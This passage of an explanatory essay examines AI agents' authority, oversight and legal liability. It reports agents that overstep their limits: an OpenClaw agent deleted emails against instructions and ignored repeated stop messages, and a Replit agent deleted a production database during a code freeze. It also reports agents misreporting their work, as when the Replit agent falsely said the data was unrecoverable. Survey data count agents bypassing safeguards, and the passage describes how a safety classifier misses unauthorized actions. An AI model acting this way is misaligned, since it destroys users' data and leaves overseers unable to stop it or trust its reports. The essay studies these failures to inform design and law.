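These are shares of flagged sessions, and they would be misleading if the safety system flagged one mode more readily than the other. Suppose 10 sessions in each mode did serious harm, and the system flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto sessions. The rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although both modes were equally harmful. Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions or the share of all sessions they represent. Users also chose their own mode, and those who choose auto mode may do different work.

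Manual approval and auto mode also differ in more than whether a human or a classifier reviews commands. Broad allow-rules stay in force under manual approval, but auto mode suspends them, so some of the harm in the manual sessions may have come from commands that never produced a prompt. That would still be a point in favor of auto mode as a product, but it would make the comparison weaker evidence of how well people review the commands they see.

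In a test described in the engineering post, an earlier version of the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what an Anthropic employee had authorized. In most of the misses the team examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The dispute over the manager's words "per action" is similar.

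The post also reports a false alarm rate, which the experiment with testers did not. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff. It applies a quick filter, then a slower review of whatever the filter stops. The filter alone would have missed only 6.6% of the unauthorized actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. By adding the review, Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer false alarms. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes systems.

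### Where in a task to ask

People push back on plans about thirteen times as often as on single commands, which suggests that they read the plans. Users see a plan before much of the work is done, and it covers choices they have views on, while a permission prompt comes mid-task, when saying no causes a delay. The higher rate doesn't show that people judge plans more accurately, because plans may simply be wrong more often than commands, and a user who rejects a plan may only want a different design.

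The designer should therefore have the agent ask its main question before it starts work, when the human can still change the direction. That isn't enough, because the agent may depart from the plan or run into something the plan didn't cover.

An agent should also ask a person just before any step that nobody can undo. According to Anthropic, about 0.8% of the actions by other companies' agents appeared irreversible. If a harness asked only about those, a person would see one prompt for every 125 actions and could reasonably be expected to read it. Claude made this estimate, and an average over all kinds of work may be far too low for a particular job, such as the refund agent's, where every payment is hard to reverse.

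At the shop, the two questions coincide, because the clerk should see the plan for a large claim just before any money moves.

The timing of deferral also has to allow for the human being absent. When Claude Code runs unattended in auto mode and the classifier has blocked too many actions, the harness ends the process. The Friday agents in Electric Elves instead went on to make the decision themselves. Stopping is usually safer when the task is code, which can wait, than when a customer is waiting for her money.

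### What users complain about

Companies' usage data can't show what users wanted from their agents. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They sorted 120 posts about failures by hand, then used a language model to search larger samples for kinds of failure they had missed, which produced a list of 23 kinds. They excluded cases in which an agent merely lacked the ability to do the job.

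A classifier then found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts. Compared with human labels, it was right 95% of the time when it reported a failure, but it found only about two thirds of the failures. The most common complaints were that the agent kept running without making progress (15.4%), ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%), and departed from the expected or agreed course of the work (11.5%). In another 10.3%, the agent gave a false account of what it had done.

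Failures that concern the limits of an agent's authority made up 15.7%.

| Failure | What the agent does | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Scope expansion | Takes on work outside the task | 498 |
| Under-escalation | Takes a consequential step without asking | 276 |
| Security circumvention | Bypasses a safeguard to get on with the task | 88 |
| Over-escalation | Asks when it should have carried on | 81 |
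| Role violation | Makes changes when its role was to advise, for example | 52 |
| Unsanctioned delegation | Uses more helper agents, or gives them more power, than the user allowed | 42 |

Complaints about agents that didn't ask were more than three times as common as complaints about agents that asked too much. This is not a reliable estimate of the ratio in real use, because people are more likely to write about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question. To test how far such counts can be trusted, Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users scenarios for five kinds of failure and asked whether they had encountered each one. How common a failure was on Reddit was unrelated to how many of these users had encountered it.

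The users' own memories were no better. Before seeing any scenario, they described only 14 kinds of failure, yet every kind on the list had happened to at least one of them. A manager who asks her clerk whether there has been any trouble with the agent lately will probably hear about very little of it.

In the survey, users expected the failures they judged more serious to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of -0.61 across the 23 kinds). They rated security circumvention the most serious, at 4.24 out of 5, and needless questions near the bottom, at 1.93. They considered acting without asking both serious and hard to notice. Between 14 and 17 people rated each kind, and only about half of the ratings came from people who had encountered the failure, so the ratings are partly guesses. If the guesses are right, users will mostly see the agent's unnecessary questions and loosen its rules,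 without seeing the steps it should have asked about.

Changing the agent's instructions was the most common remedy overall, at 36%. For failures of authority, users leaned towards changing the agent's permissions, which is the stronger fix. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose changing permissions than people who had experienced one. The second group more often rewrote the instructions or checked the work by hand. Mittal and colleagues call this group pragmatic, but its members may also have learned that permissions are tedious to maintain.

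### What practitioners let their agents do

Organizations that build software for others have to decide these questions deliberately. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. About a third worked in safety-critical or regulated fields such as telecoms, defense, driver assistance and banking, and most of the rest worked in business software or government.

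The researchers rank an AI system's authority on five levels. At the lowest, it helps with small tasks under direct human control. At the next levels, it works within a set workflow, then within one component, then across a whole system. At the highest, which nobody reported, it works across several organizations. Authority varied within a single organization. In the driver-assistance work, for example, AI had little say in the overall architecture, more in building components, and a growing role in tidying up individual modules.

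One engineer said his colleagues had given an underwater vehicle more autonomy without repeating the planned test cycle. In a controlled test, the $5 million vehicle went off course after its third obstacle and triggered its automatic shutdown. The shutdown worked because somebody had built it separately from the part that failed. A telecoms architect similarly argued that the AI that writes code shouldn't also write the checks on it, because it will test what it built instead of what it should have built.

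From the interviews, Bosch and colleagues derive an "alignment hypothesis" that an organization can support only as much AI authority as its testing, data controls, containment and human oversight allow. Under this hypothesis, an organization that gives AI more authority takes risks it can't manage, while one that gives it less is paying for safeguards it doesn't need. At one government platform, 94% of the lead's staff used AI daily while the staff were still writing the rules, which illustrates the first problem. A bank partly illustrates the second, because it requires a human in every AI process and gives its AI little to do.

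The hypothesis is sensible but untested. It comes from the same interviews cited to support it, only one person spoke for each organization, and nobody measured whether the mismatched organizations had more accidents. The hypothesis also treats traceability and governance as background conditions. That may be right for predicting whether an agent will do damage, but they matter much more once somebody has to explain the damage. The bank's representative called missing traceability a significant issue because staff were copying AI text into their work with no record of where it came from. None of the 18 representatives described a system whose decisions people could trace from end to end.

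### An inbox and a forgotten instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent running on her Mac mini to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it, "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting mail anyway. Willison (2026) reproduced her posts and described her screenshot, in which she asks at 6:00 p.m. what is going on and then, at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, tells the agent to stop. It kept issuing commands, and she had to run to the computer because she couldn't halt it from her phone. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

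Yue's one-sentence instruction gave the agent its role (advise), its authority limit (delete nothing) and its deferral condition (wait for her approval). The instruction existed only in the conversation. The agent had permission to delete the mail, and nothing in the software blocked it from doing so. According to Yue, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the harness lost her instruction when it summarized the conversation.

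Her diagnosis fits what researchers have measured about summaries, but it is unconfirmed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply to someone who suspected that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. She wrote that she had deleted all of those she could find but might have missed one, and that she hadn't figured that part out yet. The chat recorded the commands and the times of her messages, which established what the agent did, but she would have needed the summary that replaced her instruction to establish why.

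Compaction doesn't explain the ignored stop messages either, because those messages were new. Whatever the cause, the only way she could try to stop the agent from her phone was to send it another message. A stop button has to act on the harness, because a message works only if the agent reads it and complies.

Yue had tried the same instruction on a small test inbox, where it worked. The test was reasonable, but a small inbox would not have triggered the step she blames. The shop's replay of last month's claims could miss the same problem if each claim ran in a fresh, short conversation.

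As both principal and deployer, she was the natural person to answer for the incident, and she did so publicly and with some humor. The agent also apologized, according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*, but an apology from software doesn't relieve anyone of the duty to explain. Whoever designed a compaction step that can drop a user's prohibition also owes an explanation. Read-only access to the mailbox would have prevented the loss, regardless of what the summary left out.

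### A code freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an app by chatting with an agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which barred all changes, but on the ninth day the agent deleted the live production database, with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had repeated his instructions eleven times in capital letters.

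Repeating the instruction to freeze didn't help, because Replit had no way to enforce it. Replit also used a single database for development and the live app, so an agent allowed to experiment was also allowed to destroy live data. SaaStr accepts some of the blame, because no one there had considered that the two might share a database. The refund agent's designer and manager made a similar mistake when each assumed that the other's half of the system worked in the obvious way.

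After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually (Fortune, 2025). The Stack reported that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget. The data was therefore still recoverable, but Lemkin's information about it came from the agent that had deleted it. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recovering the data. An agent's report on its own failure needs checking against a source the agent didn't write. False reports of this kind rank fourth among the Reddit complaints.

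Within days, Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and, as NDTV reported, promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. He treated the missing barrier as Replit's failure, even though Lemkin had given the agent free access to his business data. Replit began separating development databases from live ones that weekend. According to its current documentation, the database address setting in an agent's session points to the development copy, while the published app uses the live one. Because the agent doesn't have the live database's address, protecting that database no longer depends on the agent obeying instructions, as it did for Lemkin.

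This protects the live data but doesn't enforce a freeze. Replit also announced a planning-only mode, in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. SaaStr welcomed the mode but doubted that it amounted to a true freeze. A true freeze would withdraw all of the agent's write permissions until a named person restored them, and would log both the withdrawal and the restoration.

### Acne prescriptions under supervision that loosens

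*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a Nolla Health pilot, approved on October 5, 2026, in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments within limits that a Utah state agency approved beforehand. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

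The limits are in a contract as well as in the product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for twelve months, but only for services provided as Nolla's proposal describes them. If the AI prescribed something outside the proposal, the agreement would not protect Nolla for that prescription. Nolla therefore has a strong reason to enforce the list in software, whereas the instructions Yue and Lemkin wrote to their agents gave no one such a reason.

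Supervision here depends on experience. If 100 patients each get one prescription and the physician finds none of them harmful, the true rate of harmful prescriptions could still be about 3%, since at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. After 500 clean cases, the figure falls to about 0.6%. Both figures assume the physician catches every harmful prescription. If she catches 70%, they rise to about 4.2% and 0.85%. That may be good enough for a mild skin cream, and the short list keeps the possible harm small while evidence accumulates.

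The stages also change who can answer for a prescription. In the first stage, a physician has approved each prescription and can be asked why. In the second, the physician reviews it when the patient may already be using the cream, so the review protects later patients more than this one. After that, physicians never see most prescriptions, and the company has to answer for them. Each review still records a judgment by someone other than the AI, which the other two cases lacked.

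In the agreement, the state disclaims any endorsement of Nolla's AI. Patients who suffer physical harm keep every legal remedy that the agreement doesn't expressly waive. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can't grant such an agreement alone, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The agency that regulates the field must also agree, and the Division of Professional Licensing is a party to this agreement.

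That requirement didn't prevent a dispute over an earlier pilot. In January 2026, Utah agreed to let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The next day, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) defended the staged review by physicians. The regulator had taken part, but the board with the medical expertise hadn't seen the limits before they took effect, and by then it could do little about them except object.

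The shop could copy Utah's stages by having the clerk approve the first 100 refunds. At 300 refunds a day, she would finish before lunch. If one refund in fifty exceeds $200, she would have seen about two large claims, far too few to show how the agent handles them. The manager should instead count only large claims toward the 100. At six a day, this would take about seventeen days, and the claims would probably include a torn tent settled in two payments.

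## How the law treats limits, approvals and records

Nolla's limits have legal force because they are part of an agreement with the state. The shop's $200 cap is only an internal rule that customers have never seen. Long before AI agents existed, courts hearing cases about human clerks and brokers settled how far such rules bind outsiders.

### A limit the customer never heard of

The standard US summary of those cases is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). Courts often follow it, though it isn't binding law because a private body of lawyers wrote it. Under the Restatement, an agent has "actual authority" if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act as it does.

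If a human clerk had paid for the torn tent in two halves, she could point to the words "per action", but she would also need to have reasonably believed that the manager wanted her to split the payment. A clerk who knew why the cap existed could hardly claim that. She would have broken her duty to act only within her actual authority, and the shop could hold her responsible.

Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent can bind its principal without actual authority if a third party reasonably believes the agent has it and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Kleinberger's textbook *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* (2011) gives the example of an art collector who writes to an auction house that a broker will bid for him. The broker has often bid more than $50,000 for him in the past. This time the collector limits the broker to $25,000 per item but doesn't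 tell the auction house. If the broker bids $40,000, the collector has to pay.

The limit therefore binds the broker but not the auction house. That seems fair, since the collector could have mentioned the limit in his letter and the auction house had no way to discover it.

The refund agent can run into this problem even if the designer has fixed the cap. Suppose a customer honestly reports that her dog chewed her $350 tent, and the refund policy doesn't cover that kind of damage. At 9 p.m. the agent replies that the shop will refund the full price. The harness holds the payment because it exceeds $200, but nothing checks what the agent writes. The customer reads the message and buys a new tent elsewhere.

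If the agent were a human employee, the customer would have a good argument that she reasonably believed it could approve the refund. The shop put the agent in a chat window labeled "Refunds" and let it settle claims all day, and the price of one tent is an ordinary amount to refund. Her belief would be much less reasonable if the agent had promised $5,000, or if a notice above the chat had said that staff must approve refunds over $200. Such a notice is easy to add, and a limit in the harness can't replace it because customers can't see the harness.

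The appearance of authority has to come from the shop. In another of Kleinberger's examples, a con man uses forged brochures to sell burial insurance, and the victim has no claim against the company the con man pretended to represent. Similarly, the refund agent couldn't create authority just by writing "I can approve any refund". Withdrawing the agent's authority wouldn't end the appearance of it. If the agent's credential expires at 6 p.m. but the chat window stays open, a customer at 9 p.m. has no reason to think anything has changed.

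Courts disagree about whether the customer must also have lost something by relying on the appearance of authority. The Restatement doesn't require a loss, but many jurisdictions do, according to Kleinberger. Buying the new tent would help her under either rule. Apparent authority determines only whether the promise counts as the shop's. Contract law determines whether anyone can enforce a promise to pay money the shop didn't owe, and courts sometimes enforce such promises because someone relied on them.

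A third rule covers torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence and defamation. An employer is liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment, so an employee's role scope matters more here than her authority limits. Under the Restatement, an employee leaves that scope only through an independent course of conduct that isn't meant to serve any purpose of the employer. Breaking a rule isn't enough, so a clerk who carelessly pastes a customer's address into a reply to somebody else is still doing her job, even if the shop forbids her to share addresses.

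### Where the analogy with human agents fails

These rules assume that the agent is a person. According to a comment in the Restatement, a computer program can't be a principal or an agent, and programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that the Restatement qualifies this position with the words "at present" and supports it with a single article. He uses agency law as a guide to the problems AI agents raise, but doesn't argue that it applies to them directly.

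Agency law is a good guide to interpreting an AI agent's instructions. Human agents also receive incomplete instructions, and they are legally expected to infer reasonably what the principal wants and, in some circumstances, to ask. Kolt describes authority as a continuing process of interpretation, which fits the refund agent better than a fixed list of permissions does.

The analogy is much weaker on enforcement. A clerk knows that she may lose her job, savings or reputation if she oversteps, but software has none of these to lose. Kolt warns against giving it any, because an agent that valued its own money would have the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to control. He adds that AI agents often fail through incompetence rather than disloyalty, and penalties do not correct incompetence.

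The shop is therefore worse off than the art collector. After paying the auction house, the collector can try to recover the money from the broker who ignored him. The shop can't recover anything from its agent, so it can either try to recover the loss from the provider, if their contract allows it, or accept the loss.

An employer's automatic liability depends on a tort by an employee, and software is neither an employee nor able to commit a tort. So if the refund agent sends the customer's address to a stranger, the customer may have to prove that the shop itself was careless. The Restatement has a rule for careless selection, training and supervision of human agents, and Kolt suggests a comparable one for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Under such a rule, the customer could challenge the designer's decision to give a refund agent access to every customer's address.

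Kolt also quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns against copying agency law too literally. A principal's liability for an agent's torts depends on how much the principal controls the agent, so companies could reduce their liability by controlling their agents less. A shop that removed its cap and sent its clerk home would then be less exposed to liability than one that kept both. Kolt would instead look at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. In the tent case these criteria point to different parties, because the shop could most easily have added a running total but the AI company has far more money.

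Desai and Riedl (2025) are more optimistic. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, they treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and look to software engineering for the solutions. The interfaces through which programs exchange requests can block an action outright, which is arguably stronger than any discipline a human agent faces. Such an interface can block the $350 payment but not the $350 promise, which reaches the customer as ordinary text.

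Others want to change the law. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that lawmakers should adapt agency law because it cannot adequately handle parties who influence an agent from behind its apparent principal. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a proposal by O'Keefe and his coauthors to place legal duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons. Such duties could give designers a useful standard, but if an agent breached a duty, a court would still have to order a person or company to pay.

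US law already has a simpler rule for contracts. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which automated systems can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. The customer can therefore argue that the shop itself made her a promise, using its own machine. On this view, the private cap would protect the shop even less, because there is no separate agent whose authority it could limit.

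### The ground of *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A Canadian tribunal took a similar view of a chatbot in February 2024. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death, and Air Canada's chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline refused him the refund because its policy didn't allow that.

The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Lerners, a Canadian law firm, lists the elements: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, he relied on it, and he lost money as a result. The tribunal awarded him $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man because its chatbot provided inaccurate information*).

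Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

The tribunal didn't decide that a company must honor whatever its chatbot promises, though people often cite the case as proof of that. Negligent misrepresentation compensates someone for the loss they suffered by believing a careless statement. If the customer with the chewed tent had read the $350 message and not acted on it, the message would have caused her no loss. If she bought a replacement she would have needed anyway, her loss might be well under $350. To claim the full $350, she would have to enforce the promise itself.

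A company can also defend itself on this ground by showing reasonable care. Thompson notes that Air Canada failed to do so. The shop could do better if it had tested its agent on past claims and kept the results. But it shouldn't rely on stating the limit elsewhere on its website. Air Canada's correct policy was on another page, and the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have to check one part of the site against another.

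The decision carries little weight as a precedent because it came from a tribunal that handles small claims, and other courts don't have to follow it. In a message to a mailing list of academic lawyers, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases.

### Other rulings on software and authority

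In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to it. In May 2025 she allowed the age claims to go forward as a collective action. She did not decide in either ruling whether Workday discriminated. Under this theory, the legal agent is Workday, a company that can be sued. The same reasoning could apply to an AI provider that takes over a whole function for its customers.

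*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns a browser agent that shops on Amazon for its users. In March 2026 another federal judge in California barred the agent from customers' accounts, finding that it probably had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court paused the order the same month. The agent hadn't exceeded its users' instructions, so the dispute is about whose authorization counts, and a principal may not be able to authorize an agent to enter somebody else's system.

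*Quoine v. B2C2*, an older case, comes closer to software doing what its owner never wanted. A fault at a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed them. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the deals were binding. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges examined what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, since it would always do the same thing in the same circumstances. That test is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody who trained it decided how it would answer a claim about a chewed tent.

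None of these rulings decides who bears the loss when a language model breaks an instruction from its own principal.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

In California civil suits, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46, which has been in effect since January 1, 2026.

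The law is binding, but it creates no new duty, and a plaintiff must still prove every element of her claim. It also preserves all other defenses, and a defendant may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other person or entity.

If the refund agent sent a customer's address to a stranger, the shop could not defend itself by saying that the model decided to send it. The shop could still argue that the address was already public, that a careful shop could not have foreseen the disclosure, or that the provider had ignored a known fault.

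The statute excludes the defense that the AI acted on its own, but the foreseeability defense may bring much of it back. A defendant could argue instead that nobody could have predicted what the AI would do, which is a different argument but would draw on much the same evidence. Matthias based his responsibility gap on this kind of unpredictability. A judge could keep the two arguments apart by asking whether the type of harm was foreseeable, as Kiener does for answerability without fault. For example, a shop that gives an agent access to addresses can foresee that some will leak, even if it can't foresee which ones.

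The statute also doesn't decide which person or company pays. In the experiment with mock jurors, jurors shifted some of the fault first assigned to the AI to victims and users once the AI could no longer be assigned fault. A provider sued in California can still try to shift fault to victims and users by presenting evidence that they were at fault.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU AI Act, a binding regulation, comes closest to making deferral and traceability legal duties. Its main requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and systems in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

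| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions for use, assign competent people with the authority to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

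These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed that date to December 2, 2027, and the date for regulated products to August 2, 2028, so none of the four articles applies yet. Private companies' systems already on the market when the articles take effect will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

The duties probably won't apply to the refund agent either, because refunds aren't on the list. They would apply if the shop used an agent to sort job applications. The shop might then have to meet both sets of duties, because the Act counts a company as a provider if it commissions a system and puts it into service under its own name.

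Article 12 requires logs to help people identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems it doesn't list the fields a log must contain. A log could plausibly comply without recording which grant of authority covered an action, the gap that Mishra and Sharad found in ordinary logs.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it, and stop it. It doesn't generally require a human to approve each action, though for remote biometric identification two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign people who can do this oversight. Having a clerk click to approve each of 60 requests a day might therefore satisfy neither article.

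### Whether limits set in advance count as oversight

Baum and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent mainly by setting limits beforehand is compatible with Article 14. Oversight has to be effective, they reason, and reacting to individual actions can't be effective when an agent takes hundreds of small steps an hour. They match their requirements to the article's list. A readable record helps overseers monitor the system, an agenda written as reasons helps them interpret its output, and the ability to revise the agenda, together with tripwires and hand-offs, helps them override or stop it.

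Their list leaves out one of the article's five abilities, awareness of over-reliance. The omission is awkward because a manager who trusts her written limits may stop reading the record, just as a tester who gets many prompts in a row stops reading the commands.

Limits alone also seem insufficient under the article's wording. The system must allow effective oversight "during the period in which" it is in use, and the overseer must be able to override it in any particular situation and bring it to a safe halt. A $200 cap set in advance provides neither ongoing oversight nor a way to intervene. A cap combined with a staffed hand-off and a working stop control has a much better chance of meeting the requirement. Yue's inbox agent would have failed it, since she could only send the agent messages that it ignored. Baum and colleagues likewise present advance limits as a complement to intervention.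 The article does not yet apply, so no court has had to decide whether limits alone are enough.

Article 14 binds providers, while the deployer usually writes the agenda. Baum and colleagues think writing it could fall under the deployer's duties in Article 26, and the provider would have to supply a system that can follow it. But under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the heavier duties. Baum and colleagues say it is an open question whether a detailed agenda could count as such a modification. If it could, deployers would have a reason to write less detailed agendas.

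### How a missing record can hurt a defendant

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product and the software's developer as a manufacturer. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault.

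Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. It doesn't cover property or data used only for professional purposes. The $350 is a purely financial loss, so neither the shop nor the customer could use the directive to recover it. The directive also wouldn't cover SaaStr's business database.

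Suppose a woman pays a company for a home agent and asks it to tidy her laptop, and it deletes the only copies of her family's photographs. The photographs would be covered, and she claims the cost of recovering them. Once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets are protected.

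If the company has a log but doesn't disclose it when ordered to, the court must presume the agent was defective. The court must also presume this if the injured person shows an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

A company that never kept a log has nothing to disclose, so the first presumption may not arise, but the company could still be held liable. If the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove her case, for example because of technical complexity, and she shows that a defect or its causal link to the damage is likely, the court must presume it. The company would then have to explain what its agent did without any record of it. If the AI Act required a log, she might also argue that the company breached a mandatory safety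 rule by not keeping one. The company could answer that logs help explain deletions rather than prevent them, and it isn't obvious who would win.

A company that deletes logs as soon as the AI Act allows could have no evidence left when a liability claim arrives. The Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping them. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer's identity. The manufacturer normally remains liable for ten years after placing the product on the market.

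A recorded approval may also help the company less than it expects. If the log shows that the user clicked "yes" before the agent deleted her photographs, the company can argue that she contributed to her own loss. But courts judge a product's safety partly by its reasonably foreseeable use. She could reply that automatic clicking is foreseeable, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, and that a safe agent would have moved the photographs to a recoverable folder.

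Claimants rely on each country's law for losses the directive doesn't cover. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based liability for AI, including rules on disclosure, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Guidance from Singapore and NIST

Singapore's January 2026 framework for agents is voluntary. Its four parts are to assess and limit the risks before deployment, make humans meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and help users act responsibly. The second part is the most useful for the shop, since it recommends that organizations allocate responsibility among their own teams and outside suppliers. It also recommends regular checks on whether human oversight still works, because approval can become less effective over time, so a manager who followed it would test the clerk as well as the agent.

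NIST, the US standards institute, is working on the narrower problem of how to identify and authorize software and AI agents. In February 2026 its cybersecurity center published a concept paper on the subject to gather comments for a possible demonstration project. In it, the center asks how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to limit its permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need, and how to link its actions to a human's authorization so that nobody can later deny them. The paper contains mostly questions and imposes no duties.

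In the tent case, work like NIST's could establish that both $175 payments came from the manager's grant. Singapore's framework would prompt the shop to decide beforehand who should consider split payments. Neither would settle whether the shop legally owes the customer money.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cover both kinds of problem in a companion report to the *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a scientific meeting organized by Singapore. Their ten principles for managing agents include least privilege, traceable identity, auditability and human oversight. They find that some of the principles are much better established than others. They also find that no single party can ensure that an agent is reliable, because developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects share the work. This is sensible engineering advice, but each of those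 parties could cite it in court to shift blame to the others.

In a US negligence case, a plaintiff can use voluntary guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done, and a defendant can show that it followed the guidance. Ignoring the guidance wouldn't by itself trigger the EU directive's presumption for breaking a safety rule, because that presumption covers only mandatory rules. If the customer whose address leaked sued the shop for negligence, her lawyer could ask why the refund agent had access to every address when the published advice was to give it only the access it needed.
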